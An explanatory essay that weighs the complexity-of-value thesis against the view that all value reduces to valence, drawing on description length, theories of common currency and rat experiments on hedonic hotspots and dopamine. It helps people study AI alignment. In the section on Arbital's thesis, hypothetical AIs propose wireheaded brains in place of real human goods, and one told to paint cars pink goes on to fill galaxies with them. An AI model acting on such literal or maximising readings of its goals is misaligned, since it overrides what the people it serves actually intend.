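# Is human value simple at its core or irreducibly complex? The evidence from affective neuroscience

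## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a short formula could capture human values, the things people care about for their own sake. Those who hold the complexity-of-value thesis claim that no short, directly written goal would lead an AI to outcomes humans would find good. The thesis recurs in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and its defenders usually start from the variety of things people value, such as love, truth, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. Michael Johnson, a former director of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, defends the unity-of-value thesis, that all valuable things are special cases of one principle, emotional valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce pleasure,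 displeasure and emotion, offers some support for both theses. Very different pleasures engage much the same circuitry, which fits Johnson's view. Other researchers hold that the brain builds each emotion from general ingredients, including learned concepts, which fits the complexity thesis.

### Description length

In this dispute, a thing's complexity is its description length, the size of the shortest program or text that specifies it exactly. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the idea with strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string is 0001 written 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another comes from tossing a fair coin. It almost certainly has no pattern, so a programmer can do little better than put all the digits in a print command. A third string, with about four times as many 0s as 1s, falls in between, because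 a program can save only a certain fraction of the string's length.

The digits of pi look random, yet a short program can produce them for ever, as Grünwald and Vitányi observe in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008). They also show that the choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest description only by a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages. Patterns are rare, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description, but ordinary compression software gives an upper limit.

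That last fact means the simplicity thesis, if true, would be easier to prove than its rival. Johnson could prove it by producing a short description of value that works. His opponents have no equally conclusive proof, because we would also see many failed attempts if the right short description existed and nobody had thought of it.

Description length matters when writing a goal for a machine, because nothing directs the machine toward whatever the goal leaves out. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, frames the thesis around an AI that must be complete when its makers finish it and can't learn from people afterward. The makers could write and check a specification of a good future if it fit on a page of code, but if it were far too long to write by hand, they would need some way for the AI to learn it. Arbital treats an instruction such as "find out what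 people want and do that" as a separate, "meta" solution, so such an instruction could be short without refuting the thesis. The entry also excludes descriptions that are short but useless. In principle, a tiny program might pick out human-like values by re-running evolution and discarding billions of intelligent species until one resembled ours. This would require an impossible amount of computation and, if those creatures had minds, would be morally appalling.

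Short English phrases can also make a goal look simpler than it is. "Make people happy" is only three words, but a human reader fills in the rest from a lifetime among other people. A language model trained on human writing can read the phrase much as people do, because its training data supplied the missing information. The complexity-of-value thesis is about goals that have to work when nothing else supplies that information.

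### Scale, rule and contents

Several things in a mind might turn out to be simple, and it is easy to mistake simplicity in one for simplicity in another. The scale is the number the brain computes when it weighs an option. The rule is the inborn specification of what raises or lowers this number. For example, sweetness might raise it and injury lower it. The contents are the things people come to care about, such as a daughter's exam results or the good opinion of a dead teacher.

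Market prices show how far these can differ. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, describes what happens when tin becomes scarce. A mine may have closed, or somebody may have found a new use for the metal, but manufacturers who use tin don't need to know which. Either way, the price rises, they use less, and the effect spreads to tin's substitutes and to the substitutes for those. All the relevant facts reach each buyer as one number, an index that, in Hayek's words, "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing".

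The scale of a market is very simple. The rule for how a price moves is also fairly short, since a price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer. But nobody could work out a city's price list from the scale and the rule without also knowing about harvests, strikes, fashions and the uses of every alloy. Hayek himself compared this to the mind, remarking that prices coordinate different people in the way that subjective values help one person coordinate the parts of a plan.

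The comparison is weak in one respect: few people want a high price for its own sake, while many do seem to want pleasure for its own sake. It still shows why we need to sort brain experiments by whether they concern the scale, the rule or the contents before counting them for either side. A neuron whose firing tracks the worth of a sip of juice is evidence about the scale, a newborn's grimace at a bitter taste is evidence about the rule, and the emotion words of a particular language are evidence about the contents. Inferring any one of these from another takes a separate argument. For example, messy contents don't prove that the rule behind them is long, since a short rule can generate the digits of pi.

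### Valence, 'liking', 'wanting' and common currency

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, describes it as the good or bad component that pain, tiredness, grief, joy, felt desires and moods all share. In his account, valence helps people choose between actions. They imagine the outcome of each and generally take the action whose imagined outcome feels best. Valence also helps people learn, since an outcome that feels better than expected raises the value they attach to similar outcomes.

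People disagree about what valence consists of, and Johnson has a stake in the answer. Some philosophers take it to be a command about one's own experience, such as "more of this!" or "less of this!" Carruthers points out that if this is right and valence lies behind every decision, then everybody is always trying to secure certain experiences for themselves. He prefers the view that valence represents how good or bad things are for the organism. On that view, a parent at a sickbed can want the child's recovery rather than a nicer feeling. Usage also varies, and the essay *Valence & Normativity* reserves the word for a signal that keeps a thought in mind or removes it, not for how pleasant a state feels.

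Pleasure also has a side that an observer can measure. Newborn babies relax their faces and lick their lips at a sweet taste, and rats make related tongue movements. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) uses 'liking', in quotation marks, for the measurable pleasure reaction to a reward, in behaviour or in the brain, whether or not anyone consciously feels it. Without the quotation marks, the word keeps its ordinary sense. The distinction is needed because the reaction can occur without conscious pleasure. For example, a stimulus too brief for people to notice can change what they do without giving them any pleasure they could report.

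'Wanting' is the motivational pull of a reward. It usually accompanies 'liking', but one can change without the other. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, describes a familiar case in which cues for rich food drive people to eat more without a matching rise in enjoyment. Berridge and Kringelbach add a further component, reward learning, which consists of the associations and predictions that experience builds around rewards. Edmund Rolls's theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, separates these components less firmly. In his theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification explains both the effort to get a reward and the emotion on receiving it.

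A common currency is a single internal scale on which a brain compares unlike goods. A person who can choose between a concert and a pair of shoes must have some way to compare them, and a shared number would make that possible. Researchers call the worth of an option to the chooser its subjective value, and they infer it from choices. Berridge and Kringelbach use "common currency" more loosely, for a network of regions that food, sex, drugs, music and friends all activate. Such overlap is weaker evidence than a shared number would be, because one region can house separate groups of cells for separate rewards. Berridge and Kringelbach acknowledge that scans may be too coarse to tell these groups apart.

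Carruthers thinks "common scale" may be a better name than "common currency", because largely distinct brain networks handle the good and the bad. He argues that people can trade one off against the other, though no single line runs from worst through zero to best. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), a conference abstract, goes further and concludes that psychologists have conflated valence, the felt character of an experience, with a common currency, an all-purpose format for comparing options. It reports that most of the brain responses that track whether a taste is pleasant do not recur when people look at pleasant pictures. The responses that do generalise across the senses overlap heavily with the abstract value signals that brains use in choice. If the abstract is right, evidence for a common currency is not yet evidence about pleasure, which is what Johnson needs.

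### Where researchers look, and what their methods can show

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of brain areas. The nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the forebrain on the underside of the striatum, takes part in both 'liking' and 'wanting'. The ventral pallidum, just behind it, receives much of its output. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, and its activity often tracks how much a reward is worth. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies next to it on the midline, though anatomists draw the border between them in different places. The insula, a fold of cortex behind the temple, handles taste and sensations from inside the body. The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster in the temporal lobe, is crucial for learning what to fear.

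Brain scans and single-neuron recordings show correlation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common kind of scan, measures changes in blood oxygen while a person tastes, listens or chooses. A region that becomes active during a pleasure may be producing it, but Berridge and Kringelbach warn that it may equally be involved in remembering the event, appraising it or planning what to do next. The best correlational test keeps the stimulus the same and changes how pleasant it is. If people eat one food until they tire of it, and activity in a region falls for that food but not for another, the activity reflects more than sweetness.

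Showing that one thing causes another requires an intervention. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, injected each of three drugs into a patch at the base of the rat forebrain, ran weak sugar water into the animals' mouths, and counted tongue movements and paw licks. In the inner part of the patch, every drug raised the count above what the same rats had shown after a dummy injection. In the outer part, none did, and one drug slightly lowered it. Because the experimenters chose where and when to inject, they can attribute the change to the drug. The rats made no such movements before the sugar arrived, so the injections amplified a pleasure reaction rather than creating one.

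Stimulation and drugs of this kind show that activity at a site is enough to increase a reaction. Lesions, which are areas of damage, show whether normal function depends on the site. An area may meet only one of these conditions. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* explains that when damage to a structure impairs an ability, this shows that damage there is sufficient for the impairment, but not whether damage elsewhere would do the same. Strokes and tumours also do not follow anatomical borders. High-resolution scans of the lesions that Paul Broca had linked to speech in the nineteenth century showed more damage, and deeper damage, than he had described. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* cites this case in explaining why the field gradually moved towards imaging.

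The two sorts of evidence also come mostly from different animals. Ethics committees will not let researchers inject drugs into a healthy person's brain to map pleasure, so most of the precise causal work uses rats, which cannot report what they feel. People can report their feelings, but most of the human evidence comes from brain scans. An argument about felt pleasantness that relies on both sorts of evidence therefore has to generalize from one species to the other.

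### What people value and what is worth valuing

All these methods measure what people and animals respond to, choose or feel, not whether those things are worth valuing. A smoker's brain may assign a high subjective value to the next cigarette, but no scan could show whether the smoker should value it.

The unity-of-value thesis can be read as a claim about psychology or about ethics. The psychological reading implies that whatever people pursue, they pursue as a form of pleasantness, and experiments could count heavily against that. The ethical reading implies that only pleasantness is worth having. Someone who believes this could accept that people desire many different things and reply that people often want things that do not matter.

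Defenders of complexity face the same division. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* allows that some human values may have no moral relevance, and that the relevant ones might form a tractable subset. Arbital grants that nobody can finally establish the thesis without first settling what makes a value correct. One candidate it offers is the set of values people would reach after bringing their judgements and principles into balance. By that standard, brain data matter to ethics indirectly, because what people would endorse on reflection depends partly on how they come to care about anything. But if goodness does not depend on human attitudes, even a complete map of the brain's reward circuits would not settle the ethical question.

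## Arguments from theory for complex and for unified value

The complexity-of-value thesis is easiest to understand by contrast with factual reasoning, which Yudkowsky thinks does have a simple core. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit, avoid poisonous snakes and notice other people's plots. Understanding planetary orbits didn't help our ancestors have more children, yet people worked out the orbits. Arbital attributes this to a few principles that work for all factual questions, such as preferring simple hypotheses and ones that fit the evidence. An AI that learns to answer enough hard factual questions should pick up these principles and use them to answer new questions.

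According to the thesis, acting well has no such core. An AI might act well on every problem in training and then badly on the next, because the new problem depends on a separate fact about human values that training never covered.

### The parts of the complexity thesis

Arbital derives the thesis from three claims: intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. Intrinsic complexity means that what we want from an AI consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary programmer who tries to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After each correction it makes a new suggestion, first a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human living in a simulation. The programmer explains that relationships ought to be real,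 and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

Incompressibility means that attempts to reduce all these facts to one elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction happens to produce good outcomes in some other way. Arbital's examples of failed attempts include Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to the compression of sensory information. Johnson would not accept the first example, because whether Bentham failed is the question in dispute.

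Fragility is the claim that a small error in specifying human value could lose all of it. As an illustration, if an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues for this with cases where a mind has almost all human values but lacks one. Without boredom, it might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time. Without the idea that feelings should be about something real, it might enjoy the sensation of making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. If it placed no value on experience, it could make real discoveries in a universe where nobody was conscious to enjoy them.

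Complexity doesn't guarantee fragility. A photograph takes a large file to describe but is usually still recognisable with a twentieth of it blanked out, while a telephone number is short and one wrong digit ruins it. Yudkowsky says that only some omissions would destroy everything, so his claim that value is fragile depends on whether his examples are right. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, would deny that the mind with the pleasant delusions had lost anything.

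Arbital also says the thesis is true if, given workable and acceptable ways of building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to write down an AI's goals briefly and still get enough of the possible value. "Enough" might mean 90 per cent, or even 20. Showing that the right short formula exists would not refute the thesis, because people must also be able to tell it reliably from a thousand plausible failures.

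The entry's author gives examples, in a comment under it, of the indirect, or "meta", designs that fall outside the thesis. One AI might work out what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Another might learn values from labelled examples and ask about ambiguous cases. Yudkowsky favours an approach of this kind, and *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) recommends that an AI learn human values in detail and use them as the basis for further reflection. He thinks the problem can be solved, but not simply. According to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule for turning observations of people into their true values.

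Another commenter doubts that the complexity of value makes much practical difference. The commenter argues that even people who were certain they wanted only diamonds wouldn't commit forever to one exact specification of "diamond", so they would want an indirect method anyway. The reply is that complexity also affects modest tasks. For example, an AI told to paint all the cars pink needs some way to rule out going on to fill the galaxies with pink cars.

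*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* points out that complex values need not lead to a complicated future. A collector with intricate tastes might end up with one painting on a white wall. So we can't judge how long a specification of value must be by how varied a good world would look.

### Frankena's list and the reduction test

The intuitive case for complexity starts from the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. It includes pleasure and happiness, but also knowledge, beauty, friendship, fair distribution, achievement, self-expression, peace and adventure. A long list doesn't prove much by itself, since the periodic table is also long, yet protons, neutrons and electrons make up every element in it. Yudkowsky needs to show that the items on Frankena's list don't similarly reduce to one another.

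Arbital offers a test for the claim that freedom matters only because free people are happier. A weak AI designed only to maximize happiness might well support freedom, since a little more freedom makes people a little happier. But according to Arbital, if the AI were powerful enough to choose any means, it would create a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would disappear. Anybody who thinks this outcome lacks something important must have valued freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

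Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* makes the related point that people may defend a single principle by appealing to other things they value. Somebody who thinks an AI need only maximise complexity might argue that it would encourage mothers to love their children, because such relationships are complicated. Yudkowsky replies that an AI really looking for complexity would ask whether anything else was more complicated. He also thinks the speaker reasons backwards, recommending complexity because it would protect love, which is what the speaker cares about. Somebody who valued only complexity would have to say that a mother's love would matter less if it became simpler.

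The same demand applies to pleasure, and some hedonists meet it. They would say friendship is good only because it feels good, and only to the extent that it does, and they would welcome the brains set to maximum happiness. They think the test shows only that most people recoil from the idea. It is hard to say whether this reaction is good evidence, because nobody has experienced such a world.

The test also reveals little about where values come from. Yudkowsky observes that a mother doesn't work out her love for her daughter from some other value. That is surely true of how mothers think, but the love might still have grown through thousands of small pleasures, all produced by the same circuitry that makes sugar pleasant. In that case her values would have a common origin in her brain, even though she doesn't derive them from one another.

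### The counting argument

Arbital gives a more mathematical reason to expect that any short formula for value will fail. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits, but only 2^(n−k) strings that are k digits shorter. Each shorter string can describe at most one of the longer ones, so at most one string in 2^k has a description exactly k digits shorter. Including even shorter descriptions at most doubles that share.

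Arbital applies this to strings of 1,000 bytes and says that fewer than 1 in 1,024 can shrink to 990 bytes. This bound is true but much too weak, because 1 in 1,024 is the figure for saving ten bits, not ten bytes. Ten bytes is 80 bits, and only about one string in 2^80, or one in a million billion billion, can shrink by that much. Only about one in 2^7,920 can shrink to 10 bytes. If a full specification of value is like a typical string of its length, nobody will find a short principle behind it.

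The calculation applies to human value only if its description is like a string drawn at random, and most things that people want to describe are not. A table of the position of Mars on every night of this century would be long, yet an astronomer can generate it from the law of gravity and a few measurements. Someone who knew only the table's length and reasoned by counting strings would have concluded that such a law almost certainly didn't exist. Arbital itself holds that factual reasoning has a simple core, which implies that counting strings is a poor guide there.

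Arbital excludes the tiny program that re-runs evolution because it would be unusable and cruel. If such a program exists, however, values do have a very short description, which a random string almost never has. Values may still have no short description that anybody could use, but counting strings can't establish that.

Values might also fall in between, like Grünwald's string with about four times as many 0s as 1s. Some regularity could shorten the specification but still leave it far too long to write by hand.

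The counting argument rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a short principle. There are few such principles, so a proponent needs evidence that theirs fits, and elegance is not enough. But the fact that nobody today would switch on a powerful AI with any of the proposed simple goals proves little, because people might only need more time to think before accepting one.

### One criterion, many desires

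Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* discusses the process that produced human values, which should be a better guide than counting. Natural selection has a single criterion, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind. The simplest outcome would have been for people to want only that. They would eat because they knew food helps them reproduce, and they would have no interest in contraception.

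Yudkowsky argues that evolution had no way to build such a creature. Nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently, and no other animal's brain could foresee that fatty food in autumn would help a child survive the winter. Selection instead favoured brains that rewarded immediate things that had tended to lead to reproduction, such as eating sweet or fatty food, having sex, helping siblings and forming alliances. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had. Because evolution works in small steps, it couldn't redesign the whole system around one goal. Selection for genetic fitness alone therefore produced people with many separate desires, who use birth control, eat chocolate and listen to Bach.

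This is a good argument against inferring that human values are simple because natural selection is simple. It also makes it likely that people are born with several kinds of reward rather than one. But it doesn't establish how long the full specification is. "A thousand" is a figure of speech, and even if it were exact, a thousand rewards at one line of code each would make a fairly small program, too long for one page but short enough for a team of programmers to write.

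The argument is also compatible with Johnson's view. In Yudkowsky's account, the taste of an apple and the comfort of an ally guide behaviour in much the same way, by rewarding it. Perhaps evolution attached the same good feeling to many different triggers.

### The unity-of-value thesis

Johnson starts from that feeling. He argues that valence lies behind everything worth having, and cites Berridge and Kringelbach's finding that basic pleasures such as food overlap with higher ones such as music. If he is right, the varied goods on Frankena's list share one common ingredient, as the elements in the periodic table do.

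A goal based on a common ingredient has a short description only if the ingredient itself has a short definition. Johnson accepts that the human brain produces valence in a very complicated way. He thinks valence looks messy because researchers study it at the wrong level, and that it is a precise mathematical property of conscious experience. His candidate for that property is symmetry. Physicists can define temperature in a line or two, even though fires, friction and electric currents heat things in different ways. Whether valence can be defined as briefly is an open question. The overlap between pleasures doesn't settle it, because two pleasures could share a circuit that needs a very long description.

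In *How understanding valence could help make future AIs*, which excerpts a blog post he wrote in 2015, Johnson argues that if pleasure is "an important core part" of what people value or should value, an exact definition of it could make it easier to decide what an AI should aim for and to build that aim in. He doesn't claim to know that valence is all that matters. His condition is much weaker than the unity thesis, since pleasure could be an important part of value without being all of it. In that case, a precise definition of pleasure would make only that part easier to specify, and if Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, leaving out the rest could be disastrous.

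Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, separates whether all pleasures share a single quality from whether they can all be ranked on a single scale. He thinks that, intuitively, pleasures seem to differ in quality but can still be ranked. A hot bath and a finished crossword hardly feel alike, for example, yet most people could tell you which they enjoyed more. Things can be ranked without sharing a quality in any interesting sense, as when an insurance company puts a house fire and a broken leg on the same scale of money. Johnson's view requires pleasures to share a quality as well as a scale.

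### "How else could animals choose?"

One argument for a single scale of value comes from the study of animal behaviour and doesn't depend on evidence from inside the brain. An animal that is hungry, thirsty, cold and threatened by a hawk can't eat, drink, find shelter and flee all at once. To choose well, it has to weigh each need against the others, and this seems to require a common measure. David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued along these lines in the 1970s. John McNamara and Alasdair Houston later developed a version in which the measure is the animal's expected reproductive success.

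An animal could also choose by a fixed order of priorities, always fleeing before it drinks and drinking before it eats, but it would starve wherever a hawk was usually in view. Real animals take small risks for large meals, which suggests that amounts matter as well as priorities.

Even so, the argument doesn't show that an animal's brain contains or uses numbers for the value of its options. An animal's choices are consistent if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If an animal chooses consistently and can choose between any two options on a finite list, an observer can always number the options so that the animal picks the one with the higher number. Those numbers describe only the pattern of choices. McNamara and Houston's measure is clearly one that an observer assigns, since rats don't calculate how many descendants they will have.

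The argument also leaves open what the scale measures. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, notes a "striking variety" in what researchers have proposed, including biological fitness as well as pleasure and pain. Carruthers reports growing support for valence as the currency of intuitive decisions. The physiologist Michel Cabanac made the best-known early case for pleasure. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that animals and people settle conflicts between motives simply by maximising pleasure.

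Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) describes one of Cabanac's experiments. He first asked people to rate the pleasure of playing a video game, then had them rate how unpleasant the cold felt in a room as he cooled it. Finally, he let them play while the room got colder. By Cabanac's account, they stopped every time as soon as their displeasure at the cold just outweighed their pleasure in the game. For example, we would expect a player who had rated the game 40 to stop at about the temperature they had rated minus 40.

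This is a neat result because people rated the game and the cold separately, and the ratings still predicted when they would stop. But the experiment can't support Cabanac's conclusion that pleasure decides "any, and I mean any" decision. People play video games for fun and avoid cold rooms because they are uncomfortable, so pleasure was bound to matter here. Setting the cold against a promise to a friend would have been more revealing. The claim is even weaker for animals, because Cabanac measures an animal's pleasure by what it chooses, so whatever it chooses counts as the most pleasant option.

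In a later study, *Decision making*, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007) had people read descriptions of political and social problems and rate how pleasant or unpleasant they found several possible decisions for each. The participants then chose among the same decisions in a multiple-choice questionnaire, and mostly picked ones they had rated as pleasant. This tendency was weaker among those who answered at leisure than among those who answered quickly. When the researchers asked for the most rational options, people still chose pleasant ones, but less pleasant than their spontaneous choices.

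Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac conclude that people decide "predominantly" by pleasure, a weaker claim than Cabanac's "any". The ratings may also reflect values that people already held. Somebody who supports prison reform because it is just will probably enjoy reading about it, in which case both the pleasure and the choice come from a belief about justice. In the last of the three experiments, shuffling the items changed which ones people picked, although they maximised pleasure as much as before. If they were choosing by how much pleasure each item gave, that pleasure seems to have depended on what they had just read.

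### What each thesis predicts about the brain

*Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* describes two ways brains might produce pleasure. On the "bolt-on view", an experience becomes pleasant when it comes with activity in a circuit common to all pleasures. That circuit might have evolved for food and sex and later become linked to music and games. On the "dissimilarity view", no such circuit exists, and the pleasure of a drink has a different physical basis from the pleasure of a song. According to the paper, the evidence so far leans towards the bolt-on view.

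Johnson's thesis fits the bolt-on view best. If the dissimilarity view were correct, he could still say that the different circuits all produce the same mathematical property. But he would lose his main evidence from neuroscience, and he would have to find the property before he could show that the circuits share it.

Yudkowsky can accept either view. Arbital suggests that people underestimate the complexity of value partly because goodness feels like a simple property. On this account, the brain does a complicated calculation and people notice only the result, which feels like a single quantity. Anyone who believes this should expect to find something like a common scale in the brain. Finding one would therefore not count against Yudkowsky's view, since both he and Johnson could have predicted it.

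Both the complexity thesis and Johnson's view allow for a long list of influences on human value. The complexity thesis predicts that many of these influences are independent, so that a person could lose one concern through injury or upbringing and keep the others. Johnson can accept a long list if everything on it matters only through valence. Even if a thousand triggers produced one feeling, the two views could still disagree about whether the triggers matter apart from the feeling.

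The predictions do conflict when a person chooses something they don't expect to make them feel better. Suppose a woman asks for a diagnosis that she is sure will make her miserable. If everything people pursue is a form of pleasantness, she must expect some relief from knowing or find the uncertainty even worse. If people value truth for its own sake, her brain could give the diagnosis a high value that doesn't come from any pleasantness, now or later. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much she values an option separately from how pleasant she finds it or expects it to be.

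## Animal experiments that raise and lower pleasure

Researchers study what causes pleasure by changing the activity of a tiny part of a rat's brain and watching how the animal reacts to sugar. The results matter to Johnson's view because it depends on very different pleasures sharing an ingredient, and a brain site that raises or lowers pleasure is an obvious place to look for one. The experiments also cast doubt on judging an animal's pleasure by what it chooses.

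### The taste reactivity test

Researchers measure a rat's 'liking' with the taste reactivity test. In a typical version, Murata and Berridge anaesthetised each rat and fitted it with thin tubes leading to its mouth and to a chosen spot on each side of its brain. At least a week later, they injected a drug or a dummy solution into the brain and waited 25 minutes, by which time the drug should have been near its peak effect. Then they pumped a millilitre of weak sugar water into the rat's mouth over one minute. Because the rat doesn't have to go and get the sugar, the test can measure how it reacts to the taste separately from how keen it is to eat.

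The researchers filmed each rat from below, using a mirror, and later reviewed the video frame by frame. They counted rhythmic tongue movements, sideways tongue movements and paw licking as 'liking', and gaping, head-shaking, face-wiping, forelimb flailing and chin-rubbing as 'disgust'. Some movements are much more frequent than others, so the scoring rules give common and rare ones equal weight. Apes, monkeys and newborn babies make related movements, which suggests that the reactions have a common evolutionary origin.

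The reactions depend on the body's needs as well as the taste. *Hedonic Hotspots*, by Smith, Mahler and colleagues, reports that rats normally gape at water about three times as salty as the sea. But when hormone injections have left them short of salt, they respond to the same water with the tongue movements they make for sugar. If this switch is inborn, the rule behind pleasure must also depend on what the body lacks, so it can't be a plain list of good and bad tastes.

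However, rats with only a hindbrain and midbrain also make these movements, licking at sugar and gaping at bitter quinine. Few people would be confident that such an animal enjoys the sugar. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that in an intact animal the forebrain controls the reaction, which is why hunger and learned preferences can change it. The reaction is therefore a better guide to pleasure than a simple reflex would be, but it can't show that a rat feels anything.

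### Hotspots and coldspots

A hedonic hotspot is a small brain site where the right chemical stimulation increases 'liking' reactions. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Kent Berridge located one in the medial shell, a part of the nucleus accumbens. They injected DAMGO, a drug that activates mu-opioid receptors, as morphine does. According to *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a news item from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, injections in the hotspot produced two to four times as many positive reactions to sugar as injections elsewhere in the medial shell. The drug also reduced negative reactions to a bitter taste by 25 per cent, so it wasn't simply making every taste stronger.

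The hotspot is about one cubic millimetre, roughly 10 per cent of the accumbens. In a coldspot towards the back of the medial shell, the same kind of drug cuts 'liking' to about half its normal level. Researchers can map the borders this precisely because many drugs cause the neurons they affect to make a protein called Fos. Staining a slice of brain for Fos shows how far from the tip of the tube the drug acted.

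The ventral pallidum has a hotspot of similar size at its rear end and a coldspot further forward. Researchers have also found hotspots in the OFC, the insula and the brainstem. Besides opioids, anandamide, a brain chemical that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis, can increase pleasure in the accumbens. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a similar effect of orexin in the ventral pallidum. Only the hypothalamus, which has a role in hunger, makes orexin, so orexin might help explain why food tastes better to a hungry animal.

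Morales and Berridge (2026) checked the two hotspots in the cortex, in the OFC and insula, by stimulating neurons with light instead of injecting drugs. Stimulating the hotspots increased 'liking', as the drugs had, and stimulating a strip between them reduced it. This makes it less likely that the earlier maps were an artifact of how drugs spread through tissue.

The drug injections increase a whole set of coordinated movements, while gapes and other signs of disgust become rarer or stay the same. Smith and colleagues cite this as evidence that the drugs don't merely make rats move their tongues more. A general boost to movement would have increased the signs of disgust too.

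The hotspots in the accumbens and ventral pallidum depend on each other. An opioid injection in the accumbens hotspot has no effect on 'liking' if the experimenter also injects naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, into the pallidal hotspot. Blocking the accumbens hotspot likewise cancels the effect of stimulating the pallidal hotspot. Naloxone in the pallidum also shrinks the patch of Fos around the accumbens injection, so the pallidum must somehow influence the accumbens in return. Smith and colleagues conclude that the two sites form a single circuit, and that raising pleasure above its normal level requires opioid activity in both. This is good evidence that pleasure has a unified mechanism, at least for sweetness.

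Normal pleasure is harder to disrupt. Rats with damage to the accumbens or the prefrontal cortex still react to sugar much as before. But rats with damage to the rear of the ventral pallidum stop showing 'liking' for sugar and instead gape and shake their heads, as if it were bitter. Temporarily shutting the area down with a drug has the same effect. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that other parts of the brain produce disgust unless the ventral pallidum inhibits them.

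Older experiments, in which surgeons removed more and more of the brain from the top down, fit this idea. Rats without a cortex react normally to sweet and bitter tastes. Rats that have also lost everything else above the thalamus, including the ventral pallidum, reject even sugar. If a lower cut also disconnects the thalamus and hypothalamus, the positive reaction to sugar returns. A rat's reaction to sugar therefore depends on a balance between several levels of the brain and doesn't require the cortex.

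### Opposite effects a millimetre apart

Murata and Berridge injected their three drugs into the olfactory tubercle, an area beneath the accumbens that receives signals about smell. They compared 13 rats with injections in its inner zone and 12 with injections in its outer zone, a millimetre or two away. In the inner zone, DAMGO raised 'liking' to 173 per cent of its level after a dummy injection, orexin to 183 per cent, and muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons, to 198 per cent. In the outer zone, DAMGO reduced 'liking' to 61 per cent, and the other two drugs made no reliable difference.

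The coldspot is less certain than the hotspot. DAMGO's effect in the outer zone was statistically significant in a direct comparison with the dummy injection, but not in an overall test across all the drugs. The paper's abstract also reports that DAMGO increased disgust there, but the detailed results show no statistically significant change.

To see whether the new hotspot activates the others, Murata and Berridge gave DAMGO to six more rats and a dummy injection to another six, then measured Fos in 22 brain regions. Fos was higher in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and OFC, but did not change significantly in the accumbens hotspot. In 22 comparisons, about one should pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. After correction for this, only an increase in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, remained significant. The evidence that all the hotspots work as one network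 therefore still comes mainly from the earlier experiments with the accumbens and pallidum.

The drugs produced no 'liking' movements until the sugar arrived, so the hotspots seem to amplify pleasure without determining what causes it. Some other process has already evaluated sugar as good by the time they act. Even a complete description of the hotspots would therefore leave out much of the rule that determines what is pleasant.

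### 'Wanting' without 'liking'

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would work to receive electrical stimulation through electrodes in their brains. Olds reported that a hungry rat often ignored food to keep stimulating itself, and he called the stimulated sites pleasure centres. Many of these sites lay along the path of the neurons that release dopamine in the accumbens. In 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine turned sensations into pleasures.

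Berridge and Terry Robinson used the taste reactivity test to check this. They gave rats a toxin that destroyed nearly all the relevant dopamine neurons, leaving about 1 per cent of normal dopamine levels. The rats reacted to sugar as positively as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who have also lost much of their dopamine, still give sweet tastes normal ratings.

Extra dopamine doesn't increase 'liking' either. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine run faster towards a sweet reward but show no more pleasure when they taste it. Stimulating dopamine in the accumbens hotspot makes rats as keen to eat as opioids do, but doesn't change their reactions to sugar. By the mid-1990s, Wise had given up the idea that pleasure is proportional to dopamine.

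Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) used electrodes to stimulate the lateral hypothalamus, where rats will readily work for stimulation, and the animals ate at least four times as much as normal. But they showed no more 'liking' for sugar than usual, and sometimes gaped as if it were bitter, which suggests that the current had not made food more delicious. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most of the electrodes in such experiments caused 'wanting', and that Olds's rats may have pressed their levers without getting much pleasure from it.

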